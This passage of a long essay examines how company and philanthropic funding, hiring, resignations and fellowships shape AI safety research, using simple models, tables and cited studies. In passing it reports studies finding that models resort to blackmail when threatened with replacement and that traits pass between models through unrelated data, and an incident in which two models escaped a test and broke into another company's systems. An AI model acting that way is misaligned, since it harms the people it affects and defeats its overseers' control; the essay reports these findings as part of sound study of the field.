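| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Relative to their size, the companies published less than half as much as the universities on medicine and misinformation, and twice as much on accuracy. They may favor accuracy because customers notice wrong answers and complain, so the research helps to sell the product as well as making it safer. The universities published hardly any more than the companies on persuasion and addiction, the topics companies might be expected to be most reluctant to study. The numbers behind the table are small, though, with only eight company papers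 on misinformation, and a keyword search misses papers that use different words. The count also ends in March 2025, and developers have since begun to publish more on how people use their models.

A difference in topics doesn't show that any result is biased. Companies may also choose topics that only they can study. This explains much of their alignment research, since outsiders usually can't retrain a developer's best model or look inside it. Access is a weaker explanation for why companies don't publish more on harm after release. Only developers have the records of how millions of people use their products, so if access determined topics, they should publish the most on this one.

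There are other explanations. Those records are private, and a study of harm to users could help someone sue. Companies may also do the research without publishing it, which a count of published papers would miss. The comparison is also between employers, not funders. A professor's paper funded by a Google grant counts as a university paper, so if company money changes what professors study, the comparison understates its effect.

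Cost also affects which studies get done. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments on how a chatbot affects its users. Researchers of every kind wanted to do more of this research than they did. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had to drop a planned experiment on how people work with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant.

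AI researchers therefore face a choice similar to the cardiologists'. They can run a model through a set of test questions quickly and cheaply, or spend years and a great deal of money finding out what happens to the people who use it. A funder that wants as many papers as possible for its money will favour the test questions, even if it has no bad intentions.

Bo and colleagues also argue that researchers infer from the wording of a call for grant applications which methods the funder values, and that some therefore never apply. Their examples are OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it. Most of their participants came from one conference, few worked in industry, and the interviewees were mostly people already interested in human research. Bo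 and colleagues do such research themselves. One interviewee who reviews grant applications thought funders were becoming more open to it.

### Does the money make the difference?

Concern about company funding in AI predates the current boom. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics to the tobacco industry's methods. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described how industry had come to dominate the computing power, data and talent that AI research needs. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since become much richer and their best models much harder for outsiders to reproduce.

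In Holman and Bruner's simulation, productive researchers pass on their methods to newcomers. Citations are a rough sign of whose work others build on. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022, using the acknowledgements to identify each paper's funders. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding, mostly from public bodies and non-profits, and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

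This doesn't show that company funding leads to more citations, because companies may fund people who would have been cited a lot anyway, and some of the papers introduce software that thousands of researchers use. The overall correlation between funding type and citations was weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas say that funding accounts for 13 per cent of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent. They also call industry-funded research insular because it cites other industry-funded papers more than expected, but the same pattern was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among those with no funding. Their data cover AI in general and end in 2022, so they are weak evidence about safety research today.

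*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the source of money changes research. US federal funding for narrow fields of research sometimes falls suddenly, by 40 per cent or more, for reasons that seem to have little to do with the field's prospects. Such cuts are close to an experiment in which some researchers lose public funding at random. The paper follows researchers at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 and compares those whose field suffered such a cut with those whose field never did.

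After a cut in public funding, researchers' private funding rose by 29 per cent in fields that received any. They published about 15 per cent fewer papers, and the drop tended to be in more basic and more highly cited work. They became roughly twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent, though the extra patents were of lower quality. When a patent went to a private company, that company had funded the research in over 40 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

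The researchers' total funding also fell by 14 per cent. That alone could explain why they published fewer papers, but it is hard to see why it would double their patents. Babina and colleagues think the contracts explain more than the drop in funding does. Companies usually claim rights over the results of research they fund, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or use their results.

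This is the best causal evidence available, but its relevance to AI safety is limited. It covers few AI researchers and measures what happened to results more than which questions people asked. AI safety researchers also publish many papers and seldom seek patents. The evidence does show that company money doesn't simply replace public money when a government withdraws. In 2004 the US government cut a defence agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing the growth of corporate funding as one reason.

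### Philanthropic money

A foundation that believes in one approach to safety and funds it generously will shape which questions get asked, just as the company in the example does. Its staff may be even less likely to notice, since they have no commercial interest to be suspicious of.

AI safety research is unusually exposed to the influence of its funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the field's largest philanthropic funder, and most of its money has come from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If its staff think a line of research is unpromising, researchers who want to pursue it have few other sources of funding. They may turn to AI developers, but the developers could well hold similar views, because they and Coefficient Giving hire from the same small community.

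Critics say this has already narrowed the field. Bo and colleagues summarise a complaint that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have made people in the field think alike and kept others out. One of their interviewees, describing a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Hendrycks aimed his criticism of the enthusiasm for interpretability partly at grantmakers. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of harm caused by AI systems after release on a preoccupation with existential risk, as well as on commercial incentives.

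These are opinions about the field, some from people who compete for the same money, and they don't measure how much the donors have changed it. Comparing the projects that a large donor accepted and rejected would give better evidence. If competent projects with unpopular methods regularly ended after a rejection, the donor would be narrowing the field. The rejections would matter much less if most of those projects found money elsewhere.

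Without a few donors, there might have been very little AI safety research. Safety was still a tiny part of machine-learning research in 2019, so public funders and universities were showing little interest in supporting it. Even a donor with strong opinions broadens a neglected subject by funding it, at least at first. The case for more donors becomes stronger as the field grows, because the same opinions then determine which of many competing approaches survive.

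Critics of industry also have funders. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies and is funded by the Omidyar Network and two other foundations, and their paper recommends more disclosure. They have published their data and code, so others can check their counts, and the funding is no reason to reject them. But they also chose which risks to count as neglected, and that choice deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's choice would.

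### What might help

The most common proposal is that researchers should disclose who pays them, which they often don't do at present. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties in 49 per cent of social media papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had industry ties. These figures are probably too low. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, they could trace only 14 per cent of the years of company funding in public records.

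Many of these researchers probably didn't think they had to disclose a past grant. Journals could ask more specific questions, check the answers and keep a shared database, as the 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggests. Journals should also ask AI researchers about free computing time and early access to models, which may be worth more to them than cash.

Disclosure helps readers judge a single paper, but it can't undo industrial selection. In the example of the 100 groups, the favoured method would still spread even if every funded researcher declared the company's money on the first page. A reader who distrusted those papers as a result would wrongly doubt the researchers' honesty and still wouldn't know what the missing studies might have found. The main benefit of disclosure is indirect, since funders can only support independent researchers if they know which researchers are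 independent.

Another approach is to stop companies from choosing which researchers they fund. In *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022), Kirkham proposes that companies fund organisations rather than named individuals, so that no company can make someone's career. Kirkham also wants universities to stop counting industry money when assessing academics' performance. Both ideas would make it easier for researchers to do work that a company dislikes. They do less about selection, because a company can still choose a department where most people use the method it prefers, and a well-funded academic will publish more even if the university ignores the grant.

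In a pooled fund, several companies or donors pay into one pot and a separate panel awards the grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and some philanthropists set up such a fund for AI safety research in 2023. Pooling prevents any one company from rewarding its favourites. It doesn't remove preferences that all the companies share, such as a wish to avoid lawsuits, unless the panel can also decide what the fund is for. The money also needs to be committed in advance, or panel members will worry about whether the companies will pay again next year.

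A research partnership can be independent of the company in some respects and not in others. When Meta worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election, the two lead academics chose their own team, but from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve the experimental designs. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission".

Public funders could try to balance company money with their own, but the usual way of awarding grants may worsen the imbalance. Suppose a public agency also awards grants in the example of the 100 groups, and each grant adds as much output as a group had to begin with. The table shows the percentage of the field that uses the company's favoured method.

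| Who gets public grants | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| The most productive groups | 20 | 43 | 69 | 87 | 95 |
| Groups that would be productive without company money (here, all of them) | 20 | 27 | 36 | 46 | 56 |
| Only groups without company money | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a public funding agency rewards output, it gives its grants to groups that a company's funding has already made productive. This happened in Holman and Bruner's simulation, and several of the industry-funded heart researchers also had public grants. When the simulated agency ignored work that the company had paid for, the scientists reached the right answer more often.

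The last two policies look better partly because they are more expensive. They require 100 and 80 grants in the first round, compared with 20 for rewarding the most productive groups. A lottery among competent applicants would cost no more than the present system and would at least stop adding to the company's advantage. However, it would give some money to weaker projects.

Funding only groups without company money would be the most effective policy in the example and the hardest to defend to the people it excluded. Some of them will have taken a developer's grant because nobody else would pay for safety research, or because it came with access to a model they needed. A less drastic rule would let them apply but judge them on the work they did without the company's help, though a young researcher who has only had company money may have no such work to show.

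## Hiring, promotion and resignation

A developer can influence outside researchers through grants, but it chooses its own staff one by one and decides which of them to promote. People also choose whether to apply, stay or leave. These decisions determine who takes part when the company decides what an old promise requires.

### Why a company would hire believers

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, the economists Besley and Ghatak (2005) make the best case for an employer to hire people who share its mission. In their model, a worker's effort determines how likely a project is to succeed. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Workers who care about the mission also get satisfaction from success, which motivates them like a bonus that the employer doesn't have to pay.

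Suppose success is worth 60 to the employer, and each unit of reward, in money or satisfaction, raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The best bonus is then half the difference between 60 and what success is worth to the worker. The table leaves out the basic wage, which is the same for everyone.

| Worker | Satisfaction from success | Best bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected payoff |
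|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | 30 | 15 | 45% | 20.25 |
| Prefers a different mission | 10 | 25 | 35% | 12.25 |
| Cares only about money | 0 | 30 | 30% | 9 |

Employees who believe in a company's mission accept lower pay and work harder. If workers have very good offers elsewhere, as AI researchers do, the company has to match those offers, and believers still accept lower pay but no longer work harder than others. For example, if matching an offer takes a total reward of 50, the company pays 50 to someone who cares only about money and 20 to a believer, for whom the mission is worth the other 30.

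A shared mission also gives a company a reason to resist outside pressure. Besley and Ghatak consider donors who offer a charity money to change its mission, and they argue that the change would demotivate its staff. Investors who forced a change on a developer could have the same effect. If the change cut the believers' satisfaction from 30 to 10, the company's payoff would fall from 20.25 to 12.25, so the change would have to bring in more than 8 to be worth making. This supports the protection hypothesis. However, a developer whose staff joined to pursue one approach to safety will also find it harder to abandon that approach if it turns out to be wrong.

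The evidence for the model is indirect. As the model predicts, non-profit hospitals rely less than for-profit ones on performance bonuses for managers, but hospitals differ in many other ways. The model also assumes that employers can see what workers care about. Leaders may change the mission after hiring people for it, so Besley and Ghatak see value in trustees, dedicated leaders and perhaps promotion from within.

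### How a workforce comes to agree

In 1987, the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle in which people apply to organisations where they expect to fit in, the organisations select applicants who resemble their existing staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) explains how this cycle of attraction, selection and attrition makes an organisation's members more alike, even if nobody intends it.

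Studies of personality give the theory some support. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues) studied about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that those in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) found less variety among employees who had served longer, as one would expect if misfits leave. The evidence on who joins is weaker. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations, and found that those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement.

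None of this research measured views about AI safety, and people with similar personalities can disagree about whether to release a model. Agreement also has advantages. According to Jackson and Chung, research has linked workplace diversity to more conflict and higher turnover, but also to more innovation and better strategic decisions.

Differences in how often people leave can considerably change the makeup of a company's staff. Suppose half of a developer's 100 staff put safety first. Each year 30 per cent of them leave, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and half of all replacements are safety-first. In the first year the company loses 15 safety-first staff and 5 others and hires 10 of each, so the safety-first share falls to 45 per cent. It falls to 33 per cent after five years and settles at 25 per cent. To keep the share at half, the company would have to hire 15 safety-first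 staff among its 20 replacements each year.

This assumes that the company stays the same size, but developers have been growing very fast. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports growth rates since 2022 from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. The next table combines those rates with the invented leaving rates above and still assumes that half of all hires put safety first.

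| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Eventual safety-first share |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 27% (Google DeepMind) | 39% |
| 97% (OpenAI) | 46% |
| 152% (Anthropic) | 47% |

At Anthropic's rate of growth, departures hardly affect the share of staff who put safety first, because new hires outnumber everyone else within a year. The danger is careless hiring, since if only 30 per cent of hires put safety first, that share would fall from 50 to 34 per cent in a year. Growth of 152 per cent a year can't last, though, and departures will matter more as it slows.

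Leaders may also adjust their aims to suit their staff. In one version of Besley and Ghatak's model, the employer agrees on a mission with its workers, and its best choice is halfway between its own ideal and theirs. On a scale from 0 (all product) to 100 (all safety), leaders who prefer 80 will choose 80 if their staff agree, but 60 if their staff prefer 40. The company's values can therefore drift even if its founders' beliefs don't change.

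### Finding believers or training them

Anthropic tries to hire people who believe in its mission. It writes on its careers page that "the mission is what we're all here for", and every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. In Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalls being asked in this interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script.

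The question is sensible because it asks about a real sacrifice, but a candidate can give the right answer without sacrificing anything. Some applicants to top AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and a well-prepared one will know what to say about the mission. One writer on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, said they had told Anthropic that they would not be happy if the shares became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If that impression was right, the interview may reward people who hide their interest in money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

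A company can instead hire people without firm views and train them. In 2010 the management scholars Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian banks that made small loans to poor people and had to be profitable. BancoSol hired people with experience in either social work or banking. The two groups disagreed about what the bank was for, seriously enough to disrupt its work. Caja Los Andes hired mostly graduates with little work experience and taught them its own way of lending. It had much less conflict and combined its social and commercial aims more easily.

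Two cases can show that hiring and training might matter this much, but not that they usually do. The banks also had different founders and advisers, which could explain some of the difference. A bank with little internal conflict isn't necessarily better for its borrowers.

The comparison still suggests a problem for developers, because people who learn a mission at work learn the company's interpretation of it and may have no earlier standard by which to notice that it has changed. BancoSol's quarrelling social workers had such a standard and would have noticed. Former safety fellows hired by developers fall between these two groups, since they are new to the field but may have trained elsewhere.

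### Who moves where

Commitment to a mission seems to affect where researchers work. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's reputation for safety had attracted some leading engineers, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 after complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

Zeki's figures cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies and come from public information gathered in August 2026. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

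These ratios partly measure growth. If two companies each lose 10 people and one hires 20 while the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, even though they are equally good at keeping staff. The example of the 100 staff also depends on safety-first staff leaving more often, and these figures can't show whether they do because they don't separate safety researchers from everyone else.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people moved because of large cash offers, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science but ended up working on products. Publication rules were one reason the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic.

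If people do sort themselves by mission, the safety-first staff that one company gains are lost to another. If two developers each have 100 staff, half of them safety-first, and 30 safety-first staff at the first swap places with 30 of the other staff at the second, the safety-first shares become 20 and 80 per cent. The second company is then better protected against drift, but the first has lost most of its likely objectors. If the less careful developer is the more likely to cause a disaster, the swap has made the public less safe.

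### Three departures in 2026

Jacob Coxon moved between developers for roughly this reason, then left the industry. He had worked at OpenAI since 2023 on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he believed was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered a safety role there, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". He resigned that September.

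Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but worried that it would have to. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he kept valuable shares in OpenAI. He later promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he told AFP in November that he planned to work for a non-profit, but that slowing the companies down was now "a political problem".

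Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in August for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he had enjoyed his work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought there was a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, and wanted to study whether existing safety measures were adequate and whether researchers were on course to solve the problem.

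Bilal Chughtai had also worked on safety at DeepMind. He left in July and warned publicly in September that AI could kill everyone and that time might be running out, according to Abraham and Kalia (2026) of Reuters. He blamed a "manic race between AI companies" and called for slower development. He now works for BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*).

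All three objected mainly to the race, which no single employer could end by treating its safety researchers better. Their departures are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic or DeepMind broke a particular promise, but better evidence about the kind of agreement that hiring for a mission produces. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. If Coxon is right, Anthropic has managed to hire people who fear advanced AI, but mostly those who also think Anthropic should build it, so someone who shares the fear but rejects the strategy doesn't fit.

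Anthropic still employs people who criticise its position in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers' staff "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, developers have promoted some worried employees too. But managers can be very worried and still agree with the company's strategy, so this doesn't show whether people who reject the strategy get promoted.

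### Leaving or staying

A resignation can warn the public in a way that an internal memo can't. Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Politicians in the United States and Britain responded within about two days (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). In October Coxon testified to New York City Council that the companies were "extremely reckless given the stakes" (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

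The effect of the resignation itself is harder to judge. Amodei called for a slowdown the following weekend, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported the call. But in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Lichtenberg also points out that public anger about data centres had prepared an audience for Coxon. The size of that audience is not evidence that the warning was correct, since, as Lichtenberg notes, people may believe a claim simply because they keep hearing it.

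Researchers who leave developers can also join organisations that can hold developers to account. METR, which Engels joined, led an independent investigation with Redwood Research into the July incident and analysed more than 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Hiring for mission has often drawn staff away from such organisations, since many of Anthropic's safety researchers came from universities and non-profits. Engels moved in the other direction and brings recent experience of how a developer works. That knowledge will date quickly, though, and METR still needs developers to give it access to their models.

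How much a company loses when an employee resigns depends on who leaves and who replaces them. If half of new hires put safety first, then for every two safety-first employees who are replaced, the company ends up with one fewer on average. The loss is greater than that, because a newcomer doesn't have the same knowledge or the trust of colleagues. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and didn't work on safety, so he probably gave up little influence by leaving. DeepMind lost more when Engels and Chughtai left, because they worked directly on safety.

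Most researchers without authority over a release probably do more good by moving to an independent organisation than by staying as one objector among thousands of employees. Someone who can delay a release or refuse to approve a safety assessment has more reason to stay, because no outsider has that power and the company may replace them with someone less likely to use it. But staying only helps if they would use that power, and a senior employee who keeps waiting for a more important occasion to object may never do so.

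### Appointment by other professors

Universities also let insiders choose who joins them, since professors judge candidates for posts and tenure. Professors can mistake unfamiliar work for bad work, as many probably did when AI safety was a fringe subject. AI developers that hired for a safety mission gave jobs to people whom many university departments would have rejected.

Academic selection differs mainly in what happens after the appointment. Candidates for tenure have good reason to please their senior colleagues, but once they have it they can disagree with everyone and keep their jobs. Tenure therefore protects both dissenters and an outdated majority. Suppose one in ten professors holds a minority view, half of new appointments hold it, and 3 per cent of professors are replaced each year regardless of their views. After ten years, only about 20 per cent of professors would hold the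 minority view. In a company with the same starting share and hiring pattern that replaced 20 per cent of its staff each year, the figure would be 46 per cent. Companies can therefore lose a consensus faster than universities can, whether it is mistaken or sound.

There are also many more universities than leading developers. A researcher rejected by one department can apply to dozens of others, where different professors will judge the work. Someone who fits in at none of the leading developers can still find a job in AI safety, but will have to study those companies' models from outside.

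## How companies train new safety researchers

Safety fellowships are a common way to train for work in AI safety. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, quotes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes in 2026. AI developers run some of them, while others are independent but rely on developers' employees as mentors. Newcomers therefore often learn what good safety research looks like from people who might later hire them.

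### A newcomer at Anthropic

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in March 2025 and pair them with its researchers for six months. Fellowships now last four months, and more than 200 people have taken part.

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship don't need a doctorate, a published paper or experience in machine learning. They go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion about research. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley where many fellows sit, handles the process, and Anthropic makes the offers. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites an estimate that about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants get in. Anthropic's advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts sought people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" who would also be interested in a full-time job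 at the company, so Anthropic selects for commitment to its mission and willingness to join before any training starts.

Next, mentors who work at Anthropic pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Anthropic expects the work to fit its overall research priorities, so fellows have a real choice, but within a range of subjects the company sets. A fellow who wanted to study, for example, whether developers keep their voluntary commitments would need a mentor willing to take it on.

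Anthropic also sets the pay. Its 2026 advert offered $3,850 a week, or roughly $65,000 over four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Although their mentors are company insiders, fellows mostly use openly released models and public interfaces available to any paying customer. This makes their experiments easier for other researchers to repeat, but it also means fellows will seldom find faults in a model before its release.

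Fellows' work is meant to be public, and at the launch Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Fellows have since shown that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Others tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies and found that models would resort to blackmail when threatened with replacement. The publication of that result is weak evidence for the protection hypothesis, because it embarrassed Anthropic as well as its competitors. But sharing the goal of publishing with the company does not give fellows a right to publish when it objects.

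At the end of the fellowship, Anthropic decides whether to offer the fellow a job, and the fellow decides whether to accept. In the advert with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic wrote that "over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer". By the autumn it was reporting that "over 35% of fellows from past cohorts subsequently joined Anthropic". It has also said that over 40 per cent of its first cohort joined. Because the figures for offers and hires cover different groups, they can't be used to calculate what share of offers were accepted.

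The share with papers seems to have fallen, from "over 80%" who had "produced papers" in the advert to "over 65%" who had "published work" in the autumn. This may mean very little, because a paper can exist for months before it is published and the later figure includes people who had only just finished. At MATS, the best-known independent fellowship, the publication rate was also lower among fellows who had had less time to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows had published in a cohort that had had about two years to do so, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had had about six months.

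### OpenAI, MATS and the doctorate

| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Nearly five months | 10 to 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months | Usually three to six years |
| Who pays | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS, from donations | A university, a public funder or a company |
| Who picks the topic | The fellow, from mentors' proposals | The fellow and a mentor, around OpenAI's priorities | Mentors set an agenda, and fellows apply to the ones they like | The student and supervisor, within the grant |
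| Access to models | Mostly public models | Public models with free credits, and no internal systems | Mostly public, unless a mentor's employer allows more | Mostly public models |
| Publishing | Expected, with the mentor | OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset | Usual, with the mentor | Expected, though a sponsor's contract may delay it |
| Next job | Over 35 per cent joined Anthropic | Not yet known | About 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security | Research in a university or company |

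OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April, and the first cohort will finish on 5 February 2027. Its fairly wide range of priorities includes ethics, privacy, model testing and serious misuse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company posted the announcement hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. A five-month programme takes longer than that to arrange, so at most OpenAI chose a convenient moment to announce it, though the timing looks bad. More seriously, fellows can't replace an internal team. They can't examine an unreleased model because they have no access to internal systems, and they have no standing to object to its release.

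MATS is older and much larger. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, it reported that it had trained 446 fellows over four years, that about 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent had co-founded organisations. In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan lists Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its 2024 donors, so MATS, like much of the field, depends partly on Open Philanthropy.

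MATS's mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as non-profits and a government institute. MATS's *Anthropic* describes a stream run by that company's researchers, whose fellows often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that mentors are the programme's main clients and decide who gets in. They volunteer their time, so MATS can't make them take someone they don't want. Donors therefore pay to train people whom a developer's employees have picked, in research that the developer finds useful. But a MATS applicant who dislikes Anthropic's approach can apply to a mentor from another organisation, which Anthropic's own programme can't offer.

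A doctorate gives a newcomer years rather than months, and examiners from outside the project judge the result. But it can leave a student dependent on one supervisor throughout, and a student who starts now will graduate several generations of models later. For someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, that delay may be reason enough not to do a doctorate.

In an industry-funded doctorate, the company pays and the university awards the degree. Companies usually claim rights over research they fund, so the terms of the contract matter. Terms that delay publication can harm a doctoral student more than a professor, because the delayed paper may be one of only three or four the student can show an employer. Not every student will mind, since many of the industry-bound candidates Sauermann and Roach surveyed placed no monetary value on being able to publish. But those candidates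 may already have cared less about publishing before any company paid them.

### Which topics they learn

Garg's December 2026 post, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, is based on the project lists of MATS and three other programmes. Garg treats each fellowship project as a mentor's bet that the subject will still matter when the newcomer has become good at it. If many mentors make the same bet, a large part of the next generation of researchers will have the same skills.

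MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the summer 2026 cohort. Its columns add up to more than 100 per cent because applicants could choose several tracks.

| Track | Share of applicants who chose it | Share of people with offers who had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical (mainly experiments on models) | 76% | 85% |
| Theory | 31% | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 20% | 13% |
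| Technical governance | 17% | 16% |
| Compute infrastructure | 13% | 5% |

Most of the research is experiments on models, and the selection of applicants explains only a little of this. Three-quarters of applicants had asked for this kind of work before any mentor saw their names. They may have asked for it because they knew what mentors offer and what developers hire for, so the figures don't measure how freely they chose it.

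The length of a fellowship also limits its topics. Someone who has 12 weeks to produce a paper needs a question they can answer in that time. They can run experiments on an existing model, but they can't follow a chatbot's users for two years, however important the results might be. Newcomers can therefore learn that safety research consists of short studies, even if no mentor disapproves of long ones.

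It isn't always clear that a fellow's project is about safety. One paper by early Anthropic fellows introduced a way to train models without labelled examples, which, according to its abstract, could improve the training of the most advanced models. Critics thought this was capabilities research presented as safety research. Defenders replied that the two kinds of research overlap, that projects often lead to unexpected results, and that fellows should be able to publish anything interesting they find. The last point is right, and it is close to an argument for academic freedom. But the mentor helped choose the project, and a fellow who hopes for a job would find it hard to tell a senior researcher that the project isn't really about safety.

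Anthropic launched its fellows programme to bring people into safety research, but the programme now also trains people for other parts of the business. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027, including reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance". Both teach skills that help a company build stronger models. The separate labels at least let applicants know what they are applying for, and the safety track has grown enormously since 2025. Changes in how places are divided among the tracks would help show whether the programme is drifting away from safety.

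### How training can pass on values

Some of the influence comes before the training. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The score is a fairly weak predictor for any one person. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who was not shortlisted about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

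People who know the field well probably rank the risks in the reference order and also write better applications, so the score measures knowledge as well as values. A screen like this is a reasonable way to keep out applicants who only want a line on their CV. It is less good at identifying applicants who have thought hard about the risks and rank them differently.

Most of what a mentor teaches during a fellowship is hard to write down. By working alongside mentors, fellows learn which results are surprising, which objections deserve another week of experiments, and when to abandon an idea. These standards can be excellent, but they are hard for an outsider to examine, and a newcomer, like the graduates one of the Bolivian banks trained, has little to compare them with.

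MATS mentors grade their fellows on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The four grades rise and fall together so closely that MATS (2026) attributes 60 to 70 per cent of the variation to a single impression of overall quality. The best researchers may really be the most committed, mentors may give better marks for research to people who agree with them, or mentors may assume that a talented fellow shares their aims. The grades alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and only the second would be a serious problem for dissenters.

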